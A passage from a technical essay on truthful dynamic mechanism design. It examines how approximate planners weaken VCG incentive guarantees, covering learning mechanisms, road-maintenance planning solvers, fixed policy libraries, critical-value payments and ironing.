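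These results concern value, revenue and speed. The simulations did not measure how much a customer could gain by lying, and the theorem does not show that this gain is small, because a tree that stops after four periods has an error that more samples cannot remove.

### Why a percentage of welfare is the wrong measure

Computer scientists often rate a planner by the share of the optimal welfare it is guaranteed to reach. If a planner always reaches at least a share α, an agent can gain at most (1 − α) times all agents' combined optimal welfare by lying. In a large group, even a tiny share of that total can be a large gain for one agent.

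Suppose 100 contractors each have a job worth 1 thousand euros, and the season has room for all of them. To save time, the planner skips the last contractor on its list whenever that contractor's report is at most 1% of the reported total. The resulting plan always achieves at least 99% of the optimum. If everyone reports honestly, the last contractor gets nothing and pays nothing. If it reports 2 thousand euros instead of 1 thousand, its share rises to almost 2% and the planner includes it. The contractor gains the full 1 thousand euros its job is worth by lying, because the other 99 jobs go ahead in both cases and it still pays nothing.

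To limit the gain to 0.01 thousand euros, or 10 euros, the planner can lose at most 0.01 out of a total of 100, so it must reach 99.99% of the optimum. With 10,000 contractors, it would have to reach 99.9999%.

The 96% in the small WiFi test therefore does little to rule out gains from lying. With two channels, 50 periods and a top value of 3, welfare can be at most 300. A 4% loss near that ceiling would be 12, which is more than the 9 that a customer could get at most from a three-period stay. The actual gain from lying may still have been far smaller, since a customer can profit only from mistakes that their own report corrects.

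Sparse sampling avoids this problem in theory because its ε is an absolute amount, but its running time can increase instead. If more customers raise the largest reward and ε stays the same, C grows, and the running time has a factor of C for each period of the horizon.

### When the planner has to learn the model

These results assume that the café knows how likely each kind of customer is to arrive. A planner that must estimate these probabilities from data makes a second kind of error. Several papers prove limits on the gain from lying in this case, under different assumptions about where the data come from.

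Lyu and colleagues assume that the authority cannot experiment but has records of K independent past runs of the same policy, such as K seasons of road works. The authority also needs a class of functions that can approximate the value of every policy. If we take any function in this class and add one period's reward to its expected value at the next state, the result must be close to some function in the class. The planner is pessimistic, meaning that it rates each policy by the lowest value that fits the data reasonably well, so it tends to avoid actions with little data.

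The rewards in the records are those the agents reported, so agents may already have lied in the data, provided that each lie follows a fixed false reward function. Lyu and colleagues bound an agent's gain from such a lie by an amount proportional to K^(−1/3), whatever the other agents report. Halving this bound takes eight times as much data. Stopping the planning algorithm after a limited number of iterations adds an error that does not depend on K, as does a poor fit between the class of functions and the true values.

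The limit also contains coefficients for distribution shift, which compare the estimation error under the relevant policies with the error under the policy that produced the data. If the authority has never closed both carriageways at once, it has no data on what would happen, and the coefficient for a policy that does so may be very large. The theorem holds whatever the data cover, but its guarantee of truthfulness is useful only if they cover the relevant policies well.

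None of the coefficients in the limit on lying concerns the policies that the authority would choose without agent i. Those policies affect only the benchmark in i's charge, so they appear in the limits on how much an honest agent may lose by taking part. The authority can choose who bears this uncertainty. If it estimates the benchmark low and the others' value under the chosen policy high, the agents pay less. The opposite estimates protect the authority's revenue.

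An authority without records has to learn while the mechanism is running. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* covers problems that restart from the same state in every round and whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. An ordinary learning algorithm tries out policies that might be optimal, so it would learn too little about the best policy without contractor i, which the authority needs to calculate the charge but never carries out. The proposed algorithm therefore first explores while ignoring rewards and tries to learn enough to evaluate any policy later.

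Because of this phase, the welfare loss relative to the true VCG mechanism grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(1/2) for ordinary reinforcement learning. Over a million rounds, that is a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 2/3 here. Agents may misreport during learning by using a false reward function, but their total gain from doing so is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if others lie too. Their average gain per round therefore tends to zero.

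Many markets never restart. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, study a seller who holds auctions indefinitely while the market keeps changing. A lie can steer the market into a bad state, from which the seller may need many rounds to recover. To rule this out, they assume that any state can follow any other in a single step, with at least some minimum probability, whatever the seller does. This assumption doesn't hold for road works, because a bridge that takes months to build cannot appear in a single step.

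The seller keeps each policy for many rounds and charges nothing until the market has settled into its new pattern. It also takes every action in every state with some minimum probability. Under these rules, a bidder who misreports while the seller is learning gains at most on the order of T^(2/3) in total over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so her average gain shrinks as T^(−1/3). After a million rounds, if the constants were 1, the average would be about 0.01 per round and the total would be 10,000. The guarantee still holds if the other bidders misreport, provided they follow a fixed rule that depends only on the current state and the seller's action. It does not apply if they adapt their bids to earlier rounds.

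Forced exploration permanently reduces welfare somewhat, but it does not increase the long-run gain from lying. The seller looks for the best policy among those that try every action often enough. Once it has learned the transition probabilities, this set no longer depends on the bids, so the planner is in effect maximal-in-range. However, the bounds are weak for large problems. With S states, the minimum transition probability cannot exceed 1/S, so the bound on lost welfare grows faster than the number of states. A road programme with a million states would need an extremely large number of rounds before the bound became useful.

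In all three approaches, agents can profit from lying while the mechanism is still learning, and the theorems only limit by how much. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) try to make lying unprofitable even during learning, because early lies corrupt the data from which the mechanism learns. In their main example, a company pays several people to label images and never finds out the correct labels. It rewards each person according to how their label compares with the others', which requires knowing how honest labels are correlated. The company keeps a set of all the correlations that fit the data so far and chooses the cheapest payments that make honesty best under every one of them. As data accumulate, the set shrinks and the payments fall.

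With high probability, nobody can gain by lying in any round, as long as the others are honest. For N people and T rounds, the company overpays by a total of about N√T, up to logarithmic factors, and no mechanism of this kind can do better in the worst case. But the model assumes that people care only about the payment for the current image, not about what the company does with the labels, and that one image has no effect on the next. It therefore leaves out the reason a contractor has to lie when this year's report changes which jobs are left for next year.

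### Do agents exploit the gap?

A limit on the possible gain does not show whether anyone would pursue it. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement under Approximate VCG Mechanisms* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a simulated market where twelve households with solar panels and batteries traded electricity. Each household was a program that learned by trial and error which prices and quantities to bid. They traded in episodes of 24 15-minute slots, with demand and sunshine modelled on real household records.

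The market used VCG payments but reached only a share α of the optimal welfare. Shao and colleagues set α to values from 0.5 to 0.9. If a household's price differed from its true marginal value by more than a set tolerance, the market detected this with probability ρ (1 in most runs) and imposed a penalty Π in the same round. Nothing carried over to later rounds, unlike in reputation schemes, which depend on devices staying in the market and keeping their identities.

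With a fixed penalty, over 90% of bids were truthful to within the tolerance when α was 0.8 or more. At 0.6 or less, the programs settled on misreporting. Around 0.7, the outcome varied widely between training runs. Shao and colleagues then changed the penalty for a case near this boundary. The programs kept misreporting at half the baseline penalty but quickly and reliably learned to bid truthfully at twice the baseline. The smallest penalty that produced truthful bidding fell almost linearly as α rose.

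This is close to what their theory predicts. If a lie gains at most G and the market catches it with probability ρ, a penalty above G/ρ makes it unprofitable. Shao and colleagues put G at (1 − α)C, where C is the most that one household can add to welfare, and so arrive at the condition

$$\Pi > \frac{(1-\alpha)\,C}{\rho}$$

Their value for G is too low in general. In the example with 100 contractors, α is 0.99 and each contractor adds 1 thousand euros, so the formula limits the gain to about 10 euros, yet the last contractor gained the full thousand. The planner misses a share of everybody's combined welfare, and a single agent may be able to recover that whole share. A penalty that is certain to work has to exceed (1 − α)/ρ times the optimal welfare, which in this example is a hundred times the penalty implied by their value for G. It would also deter only lies larger than the tolerance,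 since the market does not penalize smaller ones.

The programs may not have been exploiting the planner's errors at all. The simulated market computed the best allocation, then scaled down or thinned out the trades until a share α of the welfare was left. If it scaled every trade by the same factor, and each household's value was proportional to the quantity it traded, the result would be the best of all allocations scaled down in this way. Such a planner is maximal-in-range with respect to prices, so under VCG payments no household could gain in that round by misstating its price. The misreporting would then need another explanation, such as batteries that link one slot to the next, or programs that had no reason to settle on the exact price because nearby prices led to the same trade.

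Shao and colleagues give no values for C or the baseline penalty, so nobody can check whether the formula predicts the change in behaviour near 0.7. The smallest effective penalty also fell as the tolerance rose, although the tolerance does not appear in the formula. Applying the penalty requires comparing bids with true values, which are available in a simulation, but an operator who knew them would not need to ask for bids. In a real market, the operator would have to infer a household's value from meter readings and forecasts, and would sometimes punish honest households by mistake.

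The experiment shows that simple learning programs can end up misreporting under an approximate VCG mechanism without anyone telling them to, and that a large enough penalty can stop them. It is less clear whether they gained anything by misreporting.

### Does a profitable lie cost more than it gains?

Parkes and colleagues suggest that small gains from lying are less of a concern because an ε-equilibrium is an exact equilibrium among agents for whom working out the best report costs at least ε. If finding a profitable lie takes 20 euros' worth of computing and the lie gains only 10 euros, agents won't look for it.

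This is plausible for an agent that learns only from its own experience in the market. Suppose a lie gains an average of 0.01 euros per round, while other factors make the result of a round vary by about 1 euro. The agent then needs around (1/0.01)², or 10,000, rounds to tell the gain from chance. In a market with 96 slots a day, that takes more than three months, and most of the lies the agent tries in that time will probably lose money. Sparse sampling makes profitable lies harder to find because it draws new samples every time, so some of its mistakes in one run don't occur in the next.

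But an agent with a simulator of the market can try 10,000 rounds overnight, as the programs in the energy experiment effectively did during training. That experiment did not penalize them for computing time, so it does not test the argument directly. A simulator would also reveal mistakes that recur in every run. For example, a planner that looks only four periods ahead always ignores the fifth, and a customer who knows this can plan accordingly.

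The agent also pays for the search only once. A lie that gains 0.01 euros per slot earns about 350 euros a year at 96 slots a day, and the same software may work for the neighbours. The cost of the search therefore deters lying only if it exceeds the total gain, over the time the lie keeps working, to everyone who can use it.

Some lies take hardly any search to find. The contractor that the planner skipped for being too small only had to notice why it was skipped and report a larger number. The cost of finding a lie depends on the agent's equipment and how well it understands the planner, while ε depends on how accurately the planner computes. The cost is not guaranteed to exceed ε, so an authority that relies on this argument would have to estimate both for its own market.

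## Which planning methods the requirement rules out

Unless an authority is willing to assume that lying is too much trouble, it needs a planner that makes no errors or has a proven limit on its errors. Few planning methods meet this requirement for large problems.

### How fast exact planning grows

If a problem comes with a complete list of its states, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the list. Road networks usually have too many states to list. A factored MDP instead describes each state by a set of features, such as the condition of each road and the jobs still to do, and specifies how each feature changes. For 20 roads with six levels of quality each, this description fits on a page, but the roads can be in 6²⁰ combinations of conditions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

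Exact planning is very hard relative to the length of this short description. For a discounted problem with no final period, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm that always answers correctly needs exponential time on some problems, even if P = NP. If the number of periods is at most polynomial in the length of the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and computer scientists don't expect to find a polynomial-time algorithm for these either. These results concern the worst case, and some large problems are easy. For example, if the contractors never get in each other's way, the authority can plan for each of them separately.

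When contractors interfere with each other, each additional contractor multiplies the number of joint actions as well as the number of states. *Collective Decision Making through Self-regulation* (Scharpff, 2020) models road maintenance as an MDP in which a contractor with ten jobs has 21 possible actions, because it can start or continue any of the jobs or do nothing. Five such contractors have about 4.1 million joint actions, and six have about 86 million.

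VCG payments require an extra planning problem for each contractor, with that contractor left out. If the authority settles payments in every period, it has to solve these problems again each time, as Scharpff points out, because what a contractor has already done affects what the others can still achieve. With five contractors and 46 periods, this means up to 1 + 5 × 46 = 231 planning problems, although the later ones cover fewer periods. Since the extra problems only set the benchmark, the authority could solve them approximately, as long as its estimates cancel from one period to the next as the exact values do.

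### Highway maintenance with exact solvers

In the summer of 2012, the authorities in Essen closed a stretch of the A40 motorway for three months instead of restricting it to fewer lanes for two years. Traffic on the parallel motorways hardly suffered, and the closure avoided an estimated 3.5 million euros in congestion costs. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance*, Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues (2013) use this case to show how much careful planning of road works can save. They developed their model through interviews with road and rail authorities and several large contractors.

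In this model, each contractor maintains its own set of roads and can do only one job at a time. It earns a fixed fee for each completed job and has private costs that depend on the job and the period. It also pays or receives money according to the final quality of its roads, and it pays for the congestion it causes. Its profit is

$$u_i = W_i - C_i - Q_i - \ell_i$$

where W_i stands for the fees, C_i for the private costs, Q_i for the quality payment and ℓ_i for the congestion payment. The congestion payment is the total cost to traffic minus what that cost would be without contractor i's works. Suppose A's works alone would cost traffic 4 thousand euros, B's alone 3 thousand, and both together 12 thousand. A then pays 9 thousand and B pays 8 thousand, which adds up to more than the actual cost. In his dissertation, Scharpff instead divides the actual cost among the contractors.

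The quality and congestion payments tie the contractors' profits to the authority's goals, but the authority still cannot find the best plan without knowing their private costs. Scharpff and colleagues therefore added dynamic VCG payments. These guarantee honest reports only when the policy is optimal, so the team used only exact solvers. Scharpff's outline of his doctoral research, *Dynamic Contracting in Infrastructures* (2013), gives the same reason for not applying standard approximation techniques directly. It leaves open which conditions would keep a dynamic mechanism truthful with an approximate planner.

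To make exact solving feasible, the study splits each period into two stages. In the first, the planner picks a job for each contractor in turn and stores the choice. In the second, a single action carries out all the stored choices at once. This doesn't change the optimal policy, because nothing happens on the roads until the planner has chosen for everyone. With five contractors and ten jobs each, the planner needs 61 actions instead of 4.1 million. A more compact version, called activity chains, uses one action for "the first job of whoever's turn it is", another for the second job, and so on, and needs only 12. In return, the state has to include whose turn it is and what the planner has chosen so far.

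The solver, SPUDD, stores values and policies as branching diagrams that merge states with the same value. This lets it handle far more states than it could list one by one, if many of them share a value. In the first set of experiments, every job took one period and could fail. A failed job left the road as it was, but the contractor still bore the costs and could try again later. With activity chains, SPUDD solved cases with five contractors and three jobs each over 46 periods within the three-hour limit, but it did not with the other two encodings. Scharpff reports that activity chains solved all the five-contractor cases in his tests, with up to ten jobs per contractor, in about 87 minutes on average.

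Running time rose slowly with the number of jobs but roughly exponentially with the number of contractors. The reported times include computing the joint policy but not solving the extra problems needed to calculate the payments.

Scharpff and colleagues then compared three ways of planning on 60 generated cases with two contractors, each responsible for one road. The central planner minimised the total cost. Under individual planning, each contractor optimised its own plan and ignored the other. Total costs were much higher on average, because the contractors often worked at the same time. Under best-response planning, the contractors took turns finding the best plan given the other's current plan. After three rounds, the average cost lay between those of the other two methods. All three methods used the true costs, so the comparison measures how much better central planning is when everyone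 is honest, but does not test whether contractors would lie to an approximate planner.

A second scenario was closer to real maintenance contracts. Jobs could last several periods and run late, and each contractor had to service every road exactly once, choosing among alternative ways of doing it. Here Scharpff and colleagues computed only best responses and did not obtain exact joint plans for several contractors. A contractor with several roads could often find its best response within minutes, but with three roads per contractor, the computation reached the one-day time limit when the plan covered more than six periods. Without an optimal joint policy, the authority could not use dynamic VCG payments in this scenario and still guarantee honest reports.

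### Costs that the solver could not represent

The need for an exact solver also limited the kinds of cost functions that contractors could report. The model allows any function for private costs, quality payments and congestion, but writing a general function into the MDP can take exponential space. Scharpff and colleagues therefore used only linear functions in their experiments. Their congestion function had a cost for each job and an extra cost for each pair of jobs done at the same time.

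Pairwise costs cannot express every kind of congestion. Suppose a town has three bridges. Closing one adds no traffic costs, and closing any two adds 5 thousand euros. Adding up the costs of the three pairs gives 15 thousand euros for closing all three bridges, even if that cuts off the town.

The restriction on private costs prevents some contractors from reporting their costs truthfully. If a contractor can rent a crane cheaply only in May, its costs fall in May and rise again in June. No linear function of time can represent these costs, so the planner may find the exact optimum for a report that is wrong. The contractor has to guess which report will lead to the best plan, as it would with a greedy planner, because that depends on what the others report. Exact planning does not solve the incentive problem here, because the authority achieved it by giving up exact preference reports.

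Scharpff later relaxed part of this restriction in his dissertation, where contractors in the examples state a separate cost for each job and period, although he still limits congestion to pairs of jobs. The 2013 study also converts road quality and traffic delay into money at fixed rates before planning begins. Scharpff and colleagues expect that decision-makers would rather see the possible trade-offs, which a coverage set could show them.

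### An exact solver that splits the problem

In the 2013 experiments, almost every job interfered with other contractors' jobs. On a real network, two contractors at opposite ends of the country may hardly affect each other. Scharpff developed an exact algorithm, Conditional Return Policy Search (CoRe), that takes advantage of this. It applies when contractors can affect each other's rewards but not each other's progress. For example, one contractor's work may make another's more expensive by adding to congestion, but it cannot delay the other's work.

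The total reward then consists of one part for each contractor and one for each group of jobs that interfere. CoRe stores these parts in separate graphs and combines them as it searches through sequences of actions. Once A has finished the only job that could interfere with B's, their remaining decisions no longer affect each other, and CoRe continues the search separately for each of them. Ten contractors with two options each have 1,024 combinations to search, but two independent groups of five have only 32 each.

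CoRe also calculates upper and lower limits on the value each joint action can achieve. If the upper limit for one action is below the lower limit for another, the algorithm discards the first. In many test cases with three contractors, splitting and discarding together reduced the number of joint actions to check by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Both shortcuts preserve the optimal value, so truthful reporting remains optimal under VCG payments.

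Scharpff compared the algorithms on random cases with three jobs per contractor, five to ten periods and a time limit of 30 minutes. CoRe solved some of the cases with four contractors, while SPUDD solved none. He also built cases with a favourable pattern, in which each contractor's first job interferes with the first jobs of at most three others. CoRe solved these with up to ten contractors over four periods, and SPUDD with up to five. Ten contractors over four periods is a small road programme. CoRe's advantage also shrinks if most jobs interfere, because the contractors then rarely become independent.

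### What each planning method can guarantee

With VCG payments, a planning method supports a guarantee of truthfulness if it has a known limit on welfare loss that holds for any reports the contractors might make. A method that is fast and gives good results on average, but has no such limit, does not support the guarantee.

| Planning method | Limit on the loss of welfare | Main obstacle | Guarantee with VCG payments |
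|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | zero | number of contractors | exact truthfulness |
| Value iteration, stopped early | any chosen ε | number of states | ε-truthfulness |
| Sparse sampling | any chosen ε, on average | length of the horizon | gain of at most a small multiple of ε |
| Monte Carlo tree search | none at a given stopping time | no way to tell when the plan is good enough | none |
| Best-response iteration | none in general | improvements that need several contractors to move | none |
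| Local policy search | none in general | local optima | none |
| Deep reinforcement learning | none that the authority can check | errors in rarely visited states | none |

Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state. In each round, it replaces each value with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state. The largest error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. If no value changed by more than δ in the last round, the policy that follows from these values satisfies

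$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every state } s$$

This limit is an amount of money and holds for every set of reports, as ε-truthfulness requires. Suppose rewards add up to at most 100 thousand euros per period, γ is 0.9, and the authority wants to lose no more than 10 euros. It can stop when no value changes by more than about 0.56 euros, which takes at most 116 rounds. Reducing the loss to 1 euro takes only about 22 more rounds, but each round has to update every state. At a billion states per second, one round for the 20 roads would take about six weeks.

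Sparse sampling avoids this dependence on the number of states, but its tree grows exponentially with the horizon. It is also practical only when there are few actions. With 4.1 million joint actions, sampling each one just once would give the tree 4.1 million branches at its first level.

Monte Carlo tree search also builds a tree from simulated futures, but it spends most of its time on the branches that look most promising. Scharpff tested a version called UCT* on small maintenance problems. The results, averaged over the cases with each number of contractors, were very good:

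| Contractors | Optimal value | Time for exact solution | Value reached by UCT* | Time for UCT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 671.4 | 87.0 s | 671.2 | 7.6 s |
| 3 | 724.7 | 152.9 s | 724.0 | 2.5 s |

Since the gain from lying cannot exceed the loss of welfare, a contractor in the three-contractor cases could have gained at most 0.7 on average under VCG payments. But UCT* gives no limit on its error. To obtain these figures, Scharpff ran it for longer and longer until its plan came within 1% of the optimal value, which he already knew from the exact solver. An authority that has only UCT* doesn't know when to stop, because the search may have missed a valuable plan whose first steps looked unprofitable.

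A tree search that stops early may also leave some states without any action. The authority can fill these gaps with a default action, such as doing nothing, or plan again when it reaches such a state. But a search based on honest reports is unlikely to explore states that only a false report can produce, and when agents report repeatedly, the plan has to be good in those states too.

Best-response iteration has a different weakness: it changes only one contractor's plan at a time. Suppose A and B have to repair adjacent stretches of the same road, which needs to close only once if they work in the same week. Welfare is 10 thousand euros if both work in week 1, 18 thousand if both work in week 2, when the schools are closed, and 4 thousand if they work in different weeks. The planner starts with both in week 1. Moving either contractor alone would reduce welfare to 4 thousand, so the planner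 stops there, 8 thousand short of the optimum.

Now suppose A overstates its week 1 costs by 20 thousand euros. Reported welfare with both in week 1 drops from 10 thousand to −10 thousand, so the planner moves A to week 2, which brings welfare to 4 thousand. It then moves B to week 2 as well, which raises welfare to 18 thousand. The lie has increased true welfare by 8 thousand euros, and with VCG payments A receives all of that gain.

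Scharpff shows that best responses reach a Nash equilibrium after a finite number of steps if congestion depends only on how many contractors are working in an area and never falls when another joins them. However, the resulting plan can be arbitrarily poor. In his version, the contractors submit plans and never report their costs to the authority, so they cannot misreport costs, but they can still submit a misleading plan.

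Local policy search can get stuck in the same way. It starts with a rule for choosing jobs, perhaps one that weighs fees against expected delays, and adjusts the weights as long as the results improve. Reaching the best rule may require several large changes at once, each of which would make the results worse on its own. Policy iteration, an exact method that also improves a policy step by step, avoids this problem. It compares all joint actions in each state, so it would consider moving A and B together. But it has to go through the millions of joint actions that local search was supposed to avoid.

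Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values or actions with a neural network. Rădulescu and colleagues describe such function approximators as a way to cope with the exponential growth of tables, because they can generalise between similar situations. Theory does provide a limit for value iteration with approximate values. If the network is never off by more than η when it fits the updated values, the resulting policy eventually loses at most

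$$\frac{2\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

With γ = 0.9, this is 180 times η. The authority also has no practical way to find η, the largest error in any state. Training shows the average error in the states the simulation visited. The network may be badly wrong about a rare state, and a contractor may be able to steer the system into it with a false report.

Two proven limits on the gain from lying under learned models don't close this gap. The one from Lyu and colleagues depends on a fitting error that the authority would also have to know, and the one from Leon and Etesami in 2025 does not cover function approximation.

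An authority can still use a planner without a guarantee if it can separately calculate an upper bound on welfare. For example, if contractors' works can interfere with each other but never help, the authority can plan for each contractor as if it were alone and add up the results. The total is an upper bound because interference can only reduce welfare. If the bound is 730 and a neural network's plan achieves 724, the plan is at most 6 below the optimum, and no contractor could have gained more than 6 by lying.

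To promise this in advance, the authority would have to find a plan within 6 of the ceiling for any reports it might receive. With heavy interference, even the optimal plan may be far below the ceiling, so the authority could not keep that promise however long its planner ran.

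## Truthful mechanisms that do without the optimal policy

An authority that cannot limit its planner's errors can still remove agents' incentive to lie by changing how it searches for a plan or how it charges for one. Rădulescu and colleagues wrote that mechanism design "typically" needs near-optimal policies, which allows for such exceptions. Several mechanisms are truthful, either exactly or on average over the agents' types, even though their plans may be far from optimal.

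### Choosing from a fixed library

One such mechanism combines VCG payments with a maximal-in-range planner, like the one that considered only two timetables. The road authority could prepare a thousand timetables over the winter, each with its own rules for bad weather. After the contractors reported their costs, it would carry out the timetable with the highest reported welfare.

This search is cheap because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Let ν_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Then

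$$V^{\pi}(s_0; r) = \sum_{s,a} \nu_{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The frequencies ν_π do not depend on the reports, so the authority can compute them in advance. With thirty contractors and a thousand timetables, it then has to calculate 30,000 such sums. By combining these sums, it can find the best timetable and all thirty VCG benchmarks without solving the thirty-one planning problems.

For a large network, the authority would have to estimate the frequencies by simulation. If it uses the same estimates to choose the timetable and to set the charges, lying can gain a contractor at most twice the largest error in the estimates of its own value. Errors about the other contractors' values give it no reason to lie.

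Restricting the mechanism to a library loses welfare when the library leaves out the optimal policy. Dobzinski and Nisan show how to limit this loss for a seller with m identical items and n bidders, who may have any valuations in which more items are never worse. The seller divides the items into n² equal bundles, plus one for any remainder, and finds the best allocation of whole bundles. This always achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. To see why, note that some bidder holds at least m/n items in the best unrestricted allocation. If that bidder accounts for at least half of the welfare, the seller can preserve that half by giving the bidder every item. Otherwise, the seller can use that bidder's items to round everyone else's share up to whole bundles, which preserves the other bidders' welfare, more than half of the total.

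Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that no mechanism with VCG payments can guarantee more than half of the optimum without asking exponentially many questions about the bidders' values. If each bidder instead submits a short list of quantities and prices, a richer range guarantees a share of 1 − 1/(t + 1) of the optimum for any t, but the planner has to go through every group of up to t bidders. A guarantee of 90% requires t = 9, and thirty bidders form about 14 million groups of nine. Approximation algorithms that ignore incentives avoid this exponential growth in computation, but mechanisms with VCG payments cannot unless P = NP.

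Other problems are less favourable. *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects* (Buchfuhrer, 2011) finds that fast VCG-based mechanisms have poor guarantees for both problems, even compared with fast algorithms that aren't truthful. In a public project, a planner picks k items that everybody shares. A policy is more like a public project than an auction, since all agents live with the same one. The paper's results are for the worst case, so a library built by people who know the road network may do much better in an ordinary year.

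A neural network's architecture fixes a very large set of policies in advance, one for each setting of its weights. Training the network on the reported rewards is maximal-in-range only if it always finds the best setting, and in practice it can get stuck at a local optimum, as local policy search does. The authority can use neural networks safely if it trains them on invented reports, freezes them and adds them to the library before the real reports arrive. Training on last year's real reports is riskier, because a contractor that bids every year could lie now to shape next year's library.

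VCG payments no longer guarantee honesty if the authority chooses again from the library every week, taking whichever timetable is best for the remaining work. With exact values, this does at least as well as sticking to one timetable, but the authority then carries out a mixture of timetables that it has never compared with all the other possible mixtures. To restore the guarantee, it would have to include every mixture in the range and find the best one, which is a new planning problem that it must solve exactly.

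### Monotone policies and critical values

If an agent's private information is a single number, the authority can keep a crude planner and change the payments. *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) sets out the theory for agents who arrive over time and each want one thing, such as a closure slot. A planner is monotone if an agent who wins with some report would also win with any higher one, given the same reports from the others. Each winner pays its critical value, which is the lowest report with which it would still win, and losers pay nothing.

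An agent's report then determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If its true value is above the critical value, an honest report wins at a profit, and no other report lowers the price. If its true value is below the critical value, it could win only by paying more than the slot is worth to it. This argument holds even if the plan is poor.

In the two-slot problem, the greedy planner gives A the first slot if A reports more than B's 8 thousand euros, and the second slot if A reports less. A wins whatever it reports, so its critical value is 0, and it pays nothing and keeps the full 10 thousand. Under VCG payments, A gained 8 thousand by reporting 7, but here it gains nothing by doing so. B could take the first slot by reporting more than 10, but it would pay 10 for a job worth 8. Both contractors do best by reporting truthfully, so neither has a reason to correct the plan, and welfare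 stays at 10 instead of 18.

The new payments also protect honest agents from the planner's mistakes. Contractor D, who paid 8,000 euros under VCG payments for a job worth 1,000, would now have a critical value of 0.

How much welfare a monotone planner loses depends on the problem. Parkes considers a seller with one perishable item per period and buyers who each want one item before they leave. Selling to the highest remaining bidder in every period always achieves at least half of the value that a seller with perfect foresight could reach. If this greedy seller never serves a buyer who gets an item in the best plan, it sells that item to someone with at least as high a value. Each missed buyer corresponds to a different item, so the missed buyers' total value is at most that of the buyers the greedy seller serves, and the best plan can achieve at most twice the greedy seller's value.

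A better algorithm for this problem guarantees about 62% of the best value, but it isn't monotone. Parkes proves that no truthful deterministic auction can guarantee more than half of that value if buyers may refuse to take part. Requiring truthfulness therefore lowers the best guarantee for this problem from about 62% or more to 50%.

### Lies about when an agent is available

Suppose the road authority no longer knows when each contractor is free and has to ask, and A can use only the first slot. If A reports this honestly, it has to outbid B, so its critical value is 8 and it nets 2. If A claims it can use either slot, the greedy planner still puts it in the first one, but its critical value drops to 0 and it nets 10.

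Parkes rules out such lies by assuming that agents cannot report an earlier arrival or a later departure than the true one. The planner must also be monotone in time, meaning that a winner would still win if it arrived earlier or could stay longer. A shorter stay then never has a lower critical value, so an agent gains nothing by hiding part of its stay.

The assumption about arrivals is natural if agents don't know in advance that they will need anything. False reports of late departures are harder to rule out. A computing centre can run a job early and hold the results until the customer's reported departure time, which makes them useless to anyone who had to leave before then. A road authority could require contractors to keep a crew on standby until the last date they named, but this would cost honest contractors money too. Without some way to prevent such reports, no truthful deterministic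 auction of perishable items can guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare, however small.

Time also complicates the price. In an example from Parkes, Jane makes one ice cream an hour. Two buyers who are willing to wait value an ice cream at 100 and 80, and a third, who values it at 60, arrives in the second hour. If Jane charged the second-highest bid each hour, the buyer with a value of 100 would pay 80. That buyer could instead bid 61, let the other buyer go first and pay 60 an hour later. The critical value accounts for this because it is the lowest bid that would win an ice cream at any time during the buyer's stay, so the first two buyers each pay 60.

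### Ironing

Even an optimal policy may not be monotone. *An Ironing-Based Approach to Adaptive Online Mechanism Design in Single-Valued Domains* (Parkes and Duong, 2007) gives an example that can be restated with theatre tickets. A box office has three tickets left. Ann wants one, values it at 5 and needs an answer now. Bob wants two, values the pair at 500 and can wait. Later, a group that values all three tickets at 1,000 will almost certainly arrive, but there is a very small chance that a collector who would pay 5,000 for a single ticket will come instead.

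The best policy is to keep all three tickets for the group. If the collector comes after all, Bob gets his two tickets and the collector gets the third. But if Bob values his pair at 1,000, the group no longer adds anything, since it would only take his place, so the box office sells one ticket to Ann. If the collector then comes, only two tickets are left and Bob gets none, because he valued his pair more highly.

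Such a policy is still optimal on average, and dynamic VCG payments make honest reporting best only on average. Parkes and Duong require it to be best in every possible future. An optimal policy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this stronger kind of truthfulness.

Parkes and Duong repair planners with a procedure called ironing. Whenever the planner is about to serve a customer, ironing computes what the planner would have done if the same customer had reported a higher value, a longer stay or a smaller request. If any such change would have made the customer wait longer or lose, ironing cancels the allocation. It also compares these alternative reports with each other, because each would have to pass the same test. The planner receives no record of the cancellation, so its later decisions stay the same and the cancelled tickets go unused. Winners pay the critical value under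 the repaired decisions.

They tested this with a planner called Consensus, which draws 50 possible futures, finds the best plan for each and takes the action that most of these plans begin with. In a simulated coffeehouse with five WiFi channels, ironing cancelled fewer than 0.5% of allocations when it checked only reported values, and fewer than 0.8% when it also checked departure times. Total value stayed within 0.1% of what Consensus achieved alone. With up to seven arrivals per period, checking values made the program about 10 times slower, and checking both made it about 22 times slower. Rare customers with extremely high values, like the collector, raised the share of cancelled allocations to about 1% with five channels and 5% with two.

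Customers might still have gained by lying about their arrival times or the number of channels they requested, which the simulation did not check. Sparse sampling has a theoretical limit on its error and Consensus does not, but Consensus achieved much more value in this test, where sparse sampling could look only four periods ahead. Under VCG payments, an authority that wanted a guarantee would have had to choose sparse sampling despite its worse performance.

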